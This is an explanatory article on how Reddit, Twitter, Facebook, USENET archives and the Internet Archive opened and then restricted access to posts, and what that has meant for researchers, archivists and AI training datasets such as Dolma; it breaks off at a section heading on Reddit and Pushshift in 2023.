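# How Social Media Platforms Closed Their Data, and the Effects on Research, Online Communities and AI Training

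## What it means for online posts to be open or closed

Much of what people say publicly online is posted on platforms owned by companies, which decide who can read the posts, which programs can collect them and what anyone may do with the copies. For years, many platforms let researchers, archivists and hobbyist programmers collect millions of posts for free. Since 2018, and faster since 2023, platforms have ended that access, charged for it or limited it to approved users, and some now sell the same posts to companies that build AI models. People usually describe this change as a move from "open" to "closed" data, but a post can be open in one respect and closed in another.

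### One question on Reddit

Around New Year 2017, a user of Reddit, a forum site launched in 2005, asked about a Star Wars film then in cinemas: "What did you think of the ending of Rogue One?" The user posted the question to r/AskReddit, one of the site's subreddits, which are topic forums run by volunteer moderators. On the user's screen, it was a headline with room for replies underneath. Anybody with a web browser could read it without an account.

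Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, use the question as a sample record from Pushshift, an archive that had been copying Reddit since 2015. Some of Pushshift's programs collected data through application programming interfaces (APIs), the official channels through which programs request data from a platform on the platform's terms. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, point out that platforms design APIs mainly for commercial users, such as a business that uploads its videos to YouTube automatically, and that research has been an incidental benefit. Other Pushshift programs scraped, which means they collected data from the pages that users see, without going through the official channel.

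Pushshift's files store each submission (a post that opens a thread) on one line, which becomes a row when a researcher loads the file into a spreadsheet. The columns include the title, the subreddit, the author's account name, the number of comments and the score, which is upvotes minus downvotes with some noise that Reddit adds to confuse spam bots. The time of posting is a count of seconds since 1970. For example, 1483228803 is three seconds past midnight, Universal Time, on 1 January 2017. Another column records when Pushshift fetched the post, so the row is a snapshot. If the author later edited or deleted the post, the researcher's copy would not change by itself.

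Pushshift offered these files to anyone who wanted to download them. They held 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments, from June 2005 to April 2019.

AI developers downloaded them too. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from a training dataset, a very large collection of documents that its developers have gathered and cleaned. Companies that sell language models rarely describe their pretraining data, so the best-documented example of a dataset that includes Reddit posts comes from a research institute. The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in 2024. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, started with 378 million Reddit posts from Pushshift. They removed submissions under 400 characters, comments under 500 characters, comments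 with fewer than three net votes, and anything from a list of 26,123 banned or adult subreddits.

The Rogue One question is 46 characters long, too short to pass the length test by itself. A long reply that a few readers liked could have passed, but it would have entered the dataset without the question. The Dolma team trained small models on several arrangements of Reddit threads and got better results when each submission and each comment was a separate document. Reddit supplied a little under 3% of Dolma's tokens. About four-fifths came from Common Crawl, a collection of more than 250 billion web pages gathered since 2007 by a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and stores copies for a search engine, an archive or a training dataset.

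### Four levels of access

Each stage of that journey required a different kind of access. Readers on r/AskReddit needed only viewing, the ability to open the page and see the post. Pushshift needed retrieval by program, which lets software fetch the post automatically. The researcher and the Dolma team needed bulk copying, the ability to take all or a large part of the archive. To stay within the rules, all of them needed lawful reuse, which is permission under the law and any contract they had accepted to analyse, republish or train on what they held.

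A platform that caps the number of requests can leave every post retrievable and still make it impractical to copy the whole archive. When Baumgartner and colleagues wrote about Pushshift's archive of Reddit, Reddit's API returned at most 100 items per request. Collecting the archive's 5.6 billion comments at that rate would take 56 million requests.

Lawful reuse of a post depends heavily on the platform's terms of service, a contract that often forbids scraping or AI training. Section 5 of Reddit's contract, the User Agreement, covers the licence that users grant Reddit over what they post, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a filing that California law required. The person who asked about Rogue One accepted a contract of this kind by opening an account. Courts decide whether such terms also bind someone without an account who only reads or copies the page.

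Website owners also use a file named robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The file is a request and does not block crawlers by itself. Google's guidance on the file's instructions, which APH Networks' *Reddit Tries to Block Bots, Web Crawlers* reproduces, is that "it's up to the crawler to obey them."

Closure means that a platform withdraws access at one or more of the four levels, through technical, contractual or legal means or through pricing. A platform can in principle close any level and leave the others open, but viewing and scraping are hard to separate in practice, since a page that loads for an anonymous reader will often load for a program that imitates one. Reddit's recent conduct reflects this. In October 2025 it sued the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping firms, a lawsuit that Techdirt criticised in *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit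 Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). A year later it turned to viewing. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reported that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in" site, starting with tests outside the United States. Reddit said the change would improve personalisation and advertising as well as protect against scraping, and it told Fischer that most unauthorised scraping takes pages available without logging in.

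Reddit's planned limits on logged-out browsing could affect many readers. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the third quarter of 2026, or 59%, were logged out. The homepage will stay readable without an account, as will posts that people reach from a search engine or a shared link. Reddit has not yet decided what else will stay open, so people may be unable to browse communities such as r/AskReddit without an account.

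### Four hard cases

A page can be open to any human reader but closed to programs. Reddit came close to this in June 2024, when it cut the instructions in its robots.txt file to two lines, `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /`. Circuit Bulletin explains that the asterisk matches every bot and the slash stands for the root of the site, so the request covers all of Reddit. Some crawlers ignore such requests. Cyprus Mail's *reddit to update web standard to block automated website scraping* (2024) reported that TollBit, a startup that sells content licensing and so has an interest in the matter, had told publishers in a letter that several AI firms were bypassing robots.txt. Reddit therefore also slows or blocks crawlers it does not recognise.

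Reddit's ban on crawling had exceptions from the start. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that one of Google's testing tools appeared to receive a different robots.txt. Google had a deal to license Reddit's content, and Willison thought a connection likely but unconfirmed. Reddit also promised that researchers and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, would keep their access for non-commercial use. 9to5Mac reported that in 2025 Reddit restricted the Archive's Wayback Machine to the Reddit homepage. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had described the rule more exactly than the file does when he promised, in Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024), to "stay open" but require an agreement from anyone who wanted to crawl. Because anyone could view posts but crawlers needed an agreement, describing a level of access as open or closed requires saying for whom.

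A free API can have terms that forbid users to share the data they retrieve, which leaves retrieval open but mostly rules out lawful reuse. The research APIs of Meta and TikTok, which only approved researchers can use, have such terms. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers must analyse the data in environments that the platform controls or approves, and the terms limit how they may combine and publish it. Meta forbids linking its data to outside datasets without prior written approval, and TikTok forbids combining its data with other information about the same user or device. A scholar can therefore publish a finding about a set of posts but cannot give the posts to a sceptical colleague, who has to apply to the platform for access.

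A dataset can be open to viewing, retrieval and bulk copying while its licence forbids use for AI. Nothing in the file enforces the licence, and a breach would be hard to detect because AI companies rarely publish the contents of their training data. It is also not obvious that the person who compiled the dataset has the right to set or waive such terms. Pushshift asked its users only for a citation, although other people had written every post in it. Soldaini and colleagues, who released Dolma under an open licence, acknowledge that large web crawls may contain copyrighted material and that no current tool can reliably find it at that scale. A collection's licence therefore does not settle whether the compiler owns any of the posts or whether each one is free to reuse.

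Conversations on Discord can be closed to search engines but still open to large-scale collection. Discord is a chat platform where people talk in "servers", each a group of channels, and LWN finds that a surprising number of open-source software projects use it for support. Many servers admit anyone who asks, but search engines do not index the conversations, so people can't find them on Google. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers collected them through Discord's API. The team searched Discord's directory of public servers for every combination of up to four letters and digits and found 31,673 servers. It then requested the messages from a random tenth of them, and in a little over two weeks it had 2.05 billion messages from 4.74 million users.

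The team says it followed Discord's API rules. It replaced usernames with pseudonyms but concedes that no such process guarantees anonymity. Discord's terms treat these servers as public, but a member chatting in one might still be surprised, because programmers could copy the conversation more easily than ordinary readers could find it.

### Deletion and moderation

Posts also disappear when users delete them, which is different from closure. The study *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* deals with submissions that people deleted although they had posted under invented names or single-use accounts. Users who delete posts remove only their own words, whereas a company that closes its data restricts access to everyone's posts but leaves them on the platform. Deleting a post does not remove copies that researchers have already collected.

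Reddit's 2024 policy on public content tries to extend deletions to companies that license its data by barring them from using deleted posts, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reported. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* notes that it is unclear whether anyone can remove a single post from a model already trained on it. Removing posts before training is easy, and the Dolma team dropped those that authors had deleted or moderators had removed.

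Content moderation is the removal of posts because of what they say. On Reddit, volunteer moderators do much of it, applying their subreddit's rules and the site's. When they remove a comment, "[removed]" replaces its text, and *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) counts those markers to measure how much enforcement each subreddit carries out. A copy made before the removal still has the text. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers recorded comments through the API as people posted them, then requested them again 24 hours later to see which were gone. In ten months they collected 4,605,947 comments that moderators had removed. This method works only if a program can fetch comments freely both times, so a platform that closes its API also makes its moderation harder to study.

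The boundary between closure and moderation is not always clear. Reddit's administrators sometimes "quarantine" a subreddit, which removes it from the front page and from search engines. This restricts access, as closure does, but it counts as moderation because the administrators single out a community for its content.

### Timeline, 1980 to 2026

Mimizuka and colleagues divide the history of platform data into a "pre-API age", a "voluntary-API age" from about 2010, a "post-API age" after 2018, and a "post-post-API age". The last began with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to give researchers data. Borra, Peeters and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access in the Post-API Age*, count three eras and call the earliest a "wild west" of open developer APIs, though public conversation online is older than either scheme.

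- 1980: USENET, a network of discussion groups, opens to the public.
- 1994: Martijn Koster proposes robots.txt.
- 1995: Deja News opens a searchable archive of USENET.
- 1996: Brewster Kahle founds the Internet Archive.
- 2001: Google buys the Deja News archive.
- 2004: Facebook launches.
- 2005: Reddit launches.
- 2006: Twitter launches.
- 2007: Common Crawl's collection of web pages begins.
- 2015: Pushshift starts copying Reddit.
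- 2015: Discord launches.
- 2018: Facebook restricts its Graph API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.
- 2022: The European Union adopts the Digital Services Act.
- 2023: Twitter ends free access to its API.
- 2023: Reddit restricts free access to its API.
- 2024: Reddit signs licence deals with Google and OpenAI.
- 2024: Reddit's robots.txt disallows all crawlers.
- 2024: Meta shuts down CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.
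- 2025: Reddit limits the Wayback Machine to its homepage.
- 2025: Reddit sues Perplexity and several scraping companies.
- 2026: Reddit sets March 2027 as the end of its legacy public API, MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports.
- 2026: Reddit announces its move to primarily logged-in browsing.

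## Archives kept by outsiders: USENET, mailing lists and the Internet Archive

USENET, where the timeline above begins, had no owner. Anyone with a suitable computer and someone willing to pass them messages could run a server and keep what came through it. Much of the public conversation that survives from the 1980s and 1990s does so because people kept these copies. People who defend archives often conclude from such cases that a record is safe only if independent copies exist and the public may consult them, but this rule fits some archives better than others.

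### How USENET passed messages from server to server

Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, conceived USENET in 1979. Bellovin, who worked on the design at the nearby University of North Carolina, recalls it in *Netnews* (2023). The students wanted a message written on one computer to be readable on others, whether it announced a lecture or advertised a used car. Few universities could join the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, so USENET computers connected by telephone to exchange files.

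A message, which USENET called an article, travelled like this:

1. A user wrote an article and marked it for one or more newsgroups, such as sci.crypt for cryptography.
2. The user's own server stored the article and gave it a unique identifier. In the first version this was the server's name, a full stop and a serial number.
3. The server sent a copy to each neighbouring server that took the newsgroup. Every article carried a path, a list of the machines it had already visited, and the server skipped any neighbour on that list.
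4. The neighbour checked the identifier. If it already had the article, it dropped the duplicate. Otherwise it stored one copy, put its own name at the front of the path and sent the article on to its own neighbours.
5. Readers opened the article on whichever server they normally used.

An example in CircleID (2019) follows an article from the University of North Carolina through Duke to a Bell Labs computer called alice. By then the article's path reads "alice!duke!unc!smb", where smb is the author's login name. Alice can pass the article to any neighbour except duke and unc.

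USENET servers spread copies of each article by a method engineers call flooding. *Netnews Architecture and Protocols* (Allbery and Lindsey, 2009), the later technical standard, requires servers to pass on an article's text unchanged, so all its readers see the same thing. A server may refuse any article for any reason, but it may not correct one. According to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, the system needs no central administration. Some newer social networks also spread copies across many servers.

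An administrator who dropped a newsgroup removed it from only one machine, and removing it everywhere would have required every other administrator's cooperation. Authors also had trouble deleting their own posts. Bellovin writes that the designers thought users should be able to cancel their posts, but left the feature out because doing it securely required cryptography and they knew they could not engineer it well. Later versions had a cancel message, which each server could honour or ignore.

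In practice some servers mattered far more than others. Bellovin describes early USENET as a series of linked stars, each with a central site. Few sites had equipment that could dial out automatically, so Duke called any site that would reimburse it for the phone bill. Duke's students saw the advantage: "We avoid phone charges ourselves, and we get news sooner than anyone else." Bellovin says they did not see the danger that a central site controlled which sites could join and what those sites could read. It could cut off the sites that depended on it, but it could not erase what they already held.

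The copies were also short-lived. USENET traffic eventually became too heavy for most sites to handle, although Bellovin had guessed that it would never exceed one or two articles a day, from at most 100 sites. Disks were expensive, and administrators routinely deleted articles after a few days or weeks. As a result, hardly any of the many organisations that held current articles still had those from the year before.

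### Mailing lists

A mailing list copies messages more simply. A member emails the list's address, and the list's software forwards the message to every subscriber. To make an archive, the software also saves each message as a web page. A typical example is Taylor's (2024) message, *google groups going away feb 22*, on a list about internet history. The page has a name, an email address with "at" spelled out, a time and a few lines correcting a rumour about Google. Anyone can read it without an account.

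These archives have lasted well, partly because plain text takes up little space, but more because every subscriber receives the whole conversation by email and may keep it. If the host's archive disappears, one member with a full mailbox can rebuild most of it, and outsiders can run a second archive by subscribing. The hosts often have their own reasons to preserve the messages too. The IETF's lists, for example, record how engineers settled the internet's standards. A message by Hoenes, in *[Technical Errata Reported] RFC5537 (1981)* reports a mistake in the USENET standard. Its header gives the address of an archive at imc.org, but the IETF has a copy on its own site.

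Mailing lists hosted by a company are more exposed to deletion. Yahoo Groups combined mailing lists with web archives, shared files and photographs. When Yahoo announced in 2019 that it would delete the stored content, volunteers from Archive Team, a group that rescues material from closing websites, rushed to copy it. Verizon, which then owned Yahoo, blocked many of the accounts they were using. Members still had the messages they had received by email, but photographs and files stored only on Yahoo's servers were lost unless someone had downloaded them in time.

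### The USENET record passes to Google

Deja News, a company in Texas, began saving USENET articles in 1995 and made them searchable. It needed nobody's permission, because it received articles as any other server did but kept them instead of deleting them. The company later turned to online shopping advice, and in February 2001 it sold the archive, by then more than 500 million messages, to Google, which used it as the core of Google Groups.

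The archive started in 1995, so it lacked USENET's first fifteen years. Henry Spencer, who ran computers for the zoology department at the University of Toronto, saved articles to magnetic tape from 1981 to 1991. His 141 tapes held about two million messages. David Wiseman of the University of Western Ontario and others copied them to disk, and Google added them to the archive in December 2001, along with smaller collections from other people. The combined archive held over 700 million messages.

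Spencer's tapes preserved the record even though almost nobody could consult them for years, which complicates the rule that a record needs public access to be safe. The record survived because one person kept a copy and was free to hand it over later. Its survival was also lucky, since hundreds of other administrators had received the same articles and deleted them.

By the end of 2001, Google held most of the long-term record of USENET, a network designed without a centre. On 22 February 2024, Google Groups stopped letting users post to newsgroups, subscribe to them or read new articles, and Google shut down the server it used to exchange articles with the rest of the network. Google said that legitimate text discussion had declined as people moved to social media and web forums, and that much of what remained was spam or file sharing.

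Google also told users that they did not need to move any data, because USENET is a distributed system and their new server should already have everything. That is roughly true of recent articles but much less true of articles from 1985, because ordinary servers never received Spencer's tapes. One poster, Justisaur (2023), in *[OT] Google Groups ending support for Usenet*, wrote that there would be "no more archive for new content!"

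People can still read and search articles posted before the cutoff in Google Groups, but Google offers no bulk download of its archive. Newsgroups continue on other servers, which anyone can reach with a newsreader program, though how far back a reader can go depends on how long the server keeps articles. The Internet Archive offers large collections of old newsgroups as downloadable files, which suit a programmer better than someone looking for one conversation. If Google withdrew its archive, the public would have no equally long and searchable substitute.

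### X-No-Archive and the posters who had not expected permanence

Many people who posted to USENET before 1995 assumed their words would be gone in a few weeks. They often wrote under their real names, from university or company addresses, because the software filled those in. Deja News let anyone search by author, so a stranger could collect everything one person had posted, in a medical support group as well as in one about motorcycles. Some posters objected strongly.

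The archive's defenders reasonably replied that the authors had sent these messages to thousands of computers owned by strangers, any of whom could have saved them. But indexing a message under its author's name affects the author differently from saving it.

The compromise was a line that authors could add to the header of an article:

`X-No-Archive: yes`

Deja News left USENET articles marked "X-No-Archive: Yes" out of its archive, and Google later displayed them for a few days before dropping them. Authors used the line to tell archivists what they wanted, much as website owners use robots.txt, but archivists could ignore it.

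Authors also had to add the line when posting, so it was no use to someone who found out about the archive later. It could not have helped the people on Spencer's tapes, most of whom posted before it existed. If somebody quoted the article in a reply without the line, the archive kept the quotation. Google accepted requests to remove old articles, but authors had to show that the articles were theirs, which was difficult if they had lost the email address they had posted from.

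Each removal also leaves a gap for later readers, who may find five replies to a question that is no longer there. Archivists and authors both have legitimate claims, and the rule about independent copies does not resolve the conflict between them, because it covers whether the record lasts but not whether the people in it agreed to that.

### The Library of Congress and Twitter

In April 2010 the Library of Congress announced that Twitter would give it every public tweet since the service began in 2006 and would keep sending new ones. The agreement let the Library open tweets to researchers for non-commercial use six months after they were posted. The archive had Twitter's consent, and a national library is about as durable an owner as an archive could have.

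*How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (Gayo-Avello, 2018) explains why the Library of Congress's Twitter archive disappointed researchers who had welcomed it. The Library's agreement with Twitter barred it from offering substantial portions for download, so researchers would have had to visit in person. The collection reached 170 billion tweets, and a single search could take up to 24 hours. When the paper was written, the Library had received hundreds of enquiries, but no researcher had yet been able to use the archive.

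In December 2017 the Library of Congress announced that from 1 January 2018 it would no longer collect every public tweet, only those about events such as elections and subjects of lasting national interest. It explained that the volume of tweets was growing and that it received only their text, although more and more tweets depended on images and video. It kept the twelve years of text it had, but said, without giving a date, that the collection would remain closed until it could provide access in an affordable and sustainable way.

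Gayo-Avello built a small archive to show that archiving tweets was feasible. Twitter's API would return 100 tweets at a time to anyone who supplied their ID numbers, and in the early years those numbers were sequential, so a program could count upwards. At one request every five seconds, collecting the 1.48 billion tweets from March 2006 to July 2009 would have taken about 850 days. The paper jokingly credits a "friend" with cutting this to a month by running 30 virtual machines under separate accounts, which Twitter's rules prohibited.

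The result fitted on one desktop computer with a new €400 disk. Gayo-Avello discarded most of the information attached to each tweet, which reduced the searchable version to just under 400 gigabytes. A search for "obama" took five to ten seconds, and a deliberately extreme query for a hundred of the most common English words took about two minutes. Gayo-Avello invited readers to try the search page.

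The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Library, whose archive held more than 100 times as many tweets. The small archive had no user profiles and no record of who followed whom. Gayo-Avello estimated that a single machine could archive Twitter only until about the end of 2009, because Twitter then became too big. The terms of service also prevented academics from publishing collections of tweets. They could share lists of tweet IDs, but a colleague would then have to fetch every tweet again from Twitter, so such a list is useful only if Twitter still supplies the tweets.

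The Library's collection satisfies half the rule, because it is an independent copy. If Twitter's successor X lost or altered its early records, the Library would still have the text up to 2017. But nobody outside the Library can currently use the collection to check a claim, correct an error or notice damage. The 1.48 billion tweets on a desktop in Oviedo were more useful for research than the 170 billion in Washington.

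### The Wayback Machine and Reddit

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine works without agreements of this kind. It keeps dated copies of web pages, so a reader can enter an address and see the page as it looked on a particular day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the collection holds more than one trillion pages and that journalists, researchers and courts use it daily.

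USENET servers routinely copied articles to one another in order to deliver them. By contrast, a website sends a page only when someone requests it, and its owner can block an archive's crawler. The Internet Archive therefore depends on websites to make new copies, though not to keep the ones it already has.

Reddit blocked the Internet Archive's crawler in August 2025. Willison's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* quotes The Verge's report that the Wayback Machine could no longer crawl individual post pages, comments or user profiles. It could crawl only the homepage, which shows the popular headlines on a given day. A later question like the one about *Rogue One* might be archived as a headline, without its answers.

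Companies are supposed to pay for Reddit's content, but according to the Daily Dot article *New age of internet censorship*, Reddit spokesperson Tim Rathschmidt said Reddit had been "made aware of instances" in which AI companies broke platform rules and scraped it from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. His statement did not name the companies. The article also reports Reddit's concern for its users' privacy. Rathschmidt said Reddit's restrictions on the Archive would last until the Archive could defend its site and comply with Reddit's policies, including deleting content that had been removed from Reddit.

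Reddit is making, on its users' behalf, the same privacy complaint that USENET posters made in the 1990s. The complaint has merit, because someone who deletes an embarrassing comment on Reddit may reasonably dislike finding it in the Wayback Machine. Reddit also has a clear commercial interest, since it sells access to the same posts and a free copy elsewhere lowers the price.

Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told The Verge at the time that the Archive had a longstanding relationship with Reddit and was still discussing the matter. He responded more firmly the following February, after newspapers had begun to do the same as Reddit, calling the concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). According to the article, the Archive built the Wayback Machine for human readers, and it limits how fast anyone can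 request pages, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping.

### Newspapers block the Archive

News publishers had restricted the Archive in several ways by early 2026, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported. The Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, including the Archive's, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The New York Times uses technical barriers that go further than robots.txt, the EFF says. The Guardian still admits the crawler but, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), keeps its articles out of the Archive's API and filters them out of the Wayback Machine's public pages.

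The Guardian made its decision after finding the Archive's crawler prominent in its access logs, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, told Nieman Lab that AI businesses want orderly databases and that the Archive's API would have been an obvious place to get one. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its contents are less well structured. He also said that, in the publisher's experience, the Archive's people "tend to be good citizens".

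The number of restrictions is hard to determine. For Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) checked robots.txt files for instructions to crawlers linked to the Archive. They found 241 news sites with such instructions in January, about 80% of them owned by USA Today Co., and 382 in May. Of these, 342 were local outlets, and 93% were in the United States. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, the list also includes European media.

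Part of the rise from 241 to 382 comes from a wider search. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez added several crawler names and checked by hand some sites missing from their original database. Some of the instructions may have no effect, since Graham told them that the Wayback Machine does not use three of the names that circulate online. One of those names is on their list, and they kept it because publishers were clearly trying to block the Archive with it. Another is ia_archiverbot, the crawler that WIRED reported 23 major news sites were blocking. The counts are therefore a better measure of how many publishers want to block the Archive than of how many pages it has failed to save.

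It is also uncertain whether AI companies take news articles from the Archive. Deck and Tameez say that no publisher has confirmed a case to them. But The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* quotes Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, as saying that companies like OpenAI use both the Archive and Common Crawl, and Reddit says it knows of cases involving its own pages. Fight for the Future, an advocacy group that organised a petition against the blocks, therefore goes too far when it dismisses the danger as theoretical in *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026). The publishers' fear is plausible, but they have little direct evidence that this has happened to them.

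Publishers also have intellectual property to protect. Two of the newspaper chains on the list, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that intellectual property matters more to publishers as profits from news shrink. Publishers can keep their own archives, but a newspaper can quietly revise a story after publication, and as Fortune (2026) points out, a copy held by a third party is harder to tamper with. The Archive also preserves articles from outlets that have closed, and B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering a thinly reported part of New York State, relies on it for them.

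The Internet Archive cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study that found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, estimated that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages, so about 85% had no copy there even before the recent blocks. Graham recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times saying that the Wayback Machine held material the newspaper could not find in its own archives.

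A single organisation, the Internet Archive, runs the Wayback Machine. Attackers knocked the Archive offline for several days in October 2024, and during that time much of the older web was not available anywhere else. Keeping copies at several libraries would reduce the risk of losing access, but it would also give publishers more archives to worry about.

Graham says that the Archive is working with publishers on technical solutions. The Archive could keep collecting pages but withhold some of them from the public, which is close to what the Guardian's filtering does now. That would preserve the articles, but a reader who suspected that a story had changed could not check the earlier version. The Library of Congress accepted a six-month delay on Twitter's archive, and seven years later it had still not given researchers access.

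## API access: permission that a platform can withdraw

The Library of Congress received tweets because Twitter agreed to send them. Most researchers also relied on Twitter's consent, collecting posts through its API on a smaller scale. To use an API, a developer registers with the platform, accepts its terms and gets a key, a string of characters sent with every request. The platform can count the requests made with each key, slow them down, charge for them or cancel the key. If it cancels the key, the researcher still has the posts already downloaded but cannot use the key to collect more.

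### What the open APIs gave

Twitter opened its first API in September 2006 and later added several more. *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) explains how they differed. The REST API returned up to 3,200 of an account's latest tweets. The Search API searched tweets by keyword but covered only about the past week, and its index was incomplete. The Streaming API delivered tweets as people posted them, for up to 400 keywords or 5,000 accounts. If the matches stayed below 1% of all tweets being posted at that moment, a researcher got nearly all of them. Above 1%, Twitter sent a sample.

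Twitter's Streaming API delivered only tweets posted after a researcher's program connected, so a team studying a riot had to guess the right hashtags while the riot was still going on. Researchers could also collect a random 1% of all tweets, which by 2022 came to at least 100 million a month. Customers could buy 10% or the whole stream.

In 2021 Twitter launched a free academic API that let approved researchers collect tweets long after they were posted. They could search every public tweet back to 2006 and download up to 10 million a month.

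Facebook's Graph API, which opened in 2010, let a program request a page or a post together with its comments and likes. Researchers used it mostly for public pages and groups. Netvizz, a tool from the University of Amsterdam, turned a politician's posts and the comments under them into a spreadsheet, so its users did not need to write code. But Facebook was never as open as Twitter. Bastos notes that only a limited set of media publishers could use Facebook's feed of public posts.

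Reddit's API was free too. According to Mississippi State University's *Reddit Documentation* (2022), a registered program could make 60 requests a minute. At 100 items per request, one program would have needed about 648 days to collect the 5.6 billion comments in Pushshift's archive. Few researchers tried, because Pushshift had already collected them and offered comment search, which Reddit's API did not. Any study that used Pushshift depended on Reddit continuing to tolerate Pushshift.

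### A test of Twitter's academic API

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an API returns everything it should, because only the platform has the full record. In one test in *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues posted 3,400 tweets containing the same random string of characters, searched for the string and got every tweet back.

For a harder test, the team used a 10% sample of the tweets in 20 "online firestorms", sudden waves of public anger, which researchers had recorded between 2011 and 2014. In March 2022 the team ran the same searches through the academic API, which did not return 90,908 of the 165,267 sampled tweets. The team then requested each missing tweet by its ID number, because Twitter's error messages distinguished tweets that no longer existed from private ones. Of the missing tweets, 66,278 no longer existed, 24,209 were private and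 421 were still public, so the search had missed about 0.6% of the sampled tweets that it should have found. Twitter's paid Premium API did slightly worse on the same searches, returning 774,485 tweets against 799,033 from the free academic API.

The academic API therefore gave an almost complete record of the tweets still on Twitter, but not of everything people had posted. About 6% of tweets disappeared within a day, and more than half of the firestorm sample was gone or private after roughly ten years. Pfeffer and colleagues warn that a researcher who searches for old abuse may instead measure how well Twitter removed it. Twitter's developer agreement made this worse by requiring anyone who stored tweets to delete those that had disappeared from the site.

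Pfeffer and colleagues thought Twitter was becoming a more trustworthy partner for academia. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, the year Twitter ended free access.

### Facebook, 2018

Until 2015, Facebook's Graph API let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. A personality quiz gathered profiles this way, and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

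Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting data about their users' friends when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. That April, it announced that apps would also need its review and approval to read public pages, groups and events. Twitter began vetting developers the same year but kept its free access. Bruns argues in *After the 'APIcalypse'* that the restrictions on both platforms badly hurt research on hate speech, trolling and disinformation.

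Facebook's partial replacement was CrowdTangle, which it had bought in 2016 and later opened to academics as well as journalists. CrowdTangle showed how much attention a public post received. *The Post-API Age of Social Media Data Access* (Freelon, Monzer and colleagues, 2024), which traces how access changed on six platforms, reports that CrowdTangle's coverage of older posts was inconsistent and that it did not include comments.

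### Twitter, 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 2 February 2023 the company said it would end free access to its API a week later. It missed that date and several others, and announced its prices on 29 March. A free tier remained, but it only let users post tweets, not read them. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reported that the company was already cutting off users who did not pay while saying it was looking for new ways to serve academics.

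Researchers also lost the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a collection of material from accounts that Twitter had removed for running influence operations. According to Bastos, its final release covered 115,474 accounts and included more than a terabyte of images and video.

The cheapest plan for reading tweets cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 of them, enough for about 19 tweets a month from each of the 535 members of the US Congress. Enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Nieman Lab's *Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing a big chunk of Internet research* (2023) reprints an open letter about these prices from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. According to the letter, the most expensive Enterprise plan supplied a fifth as many tweets as the 10% sample that Twitter had offered researchers at low cost, at about 400 times the price. That implies researchers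 had been paying roughly $500 a month. Twitter later added a plan that cost $5,000 a month for 1 million tweets. Mamo, who had built news-detection software on Twitter data since 2016, pointed out that academics had previously received ten times as many for free.

The table shows what 10 million tweets, the old monthly allowance for one academic project, would cost under each arrangement.

| Access | Tweets per month | Price | Cost of 10 million tweets |
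|---|---|---|---|
| Academic API, until 2023 | 10 million | Free | $0, in one month |
| Cheapest reading plan, 2023 | 10,000 | $100 a month | $100,000, over 83 years |
| Middle plan, 2023 | 1 million | $5,000 a month | $50,000, over ten months |
| Enterprise, 2023 | By contract | From $42,000 a month | From $42,000, in one month |
| Pay per use, late 2026 | 3 million | $0.005 per tweet | $50,000, over four months |

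A project that needed 10 million tweets a month had to buy the Enterprise plan, which cost at least $504,000 a year. Pfeffer and colleagues, who were using the academic API, and Mamo both give 10 million tweets a month as the free academic allowance. Nieman Lab gives 100 million, which is close to what the free 1% stream supplied before researchers lost that as well.

### Reddit, Pushshift and Apollo, 2023

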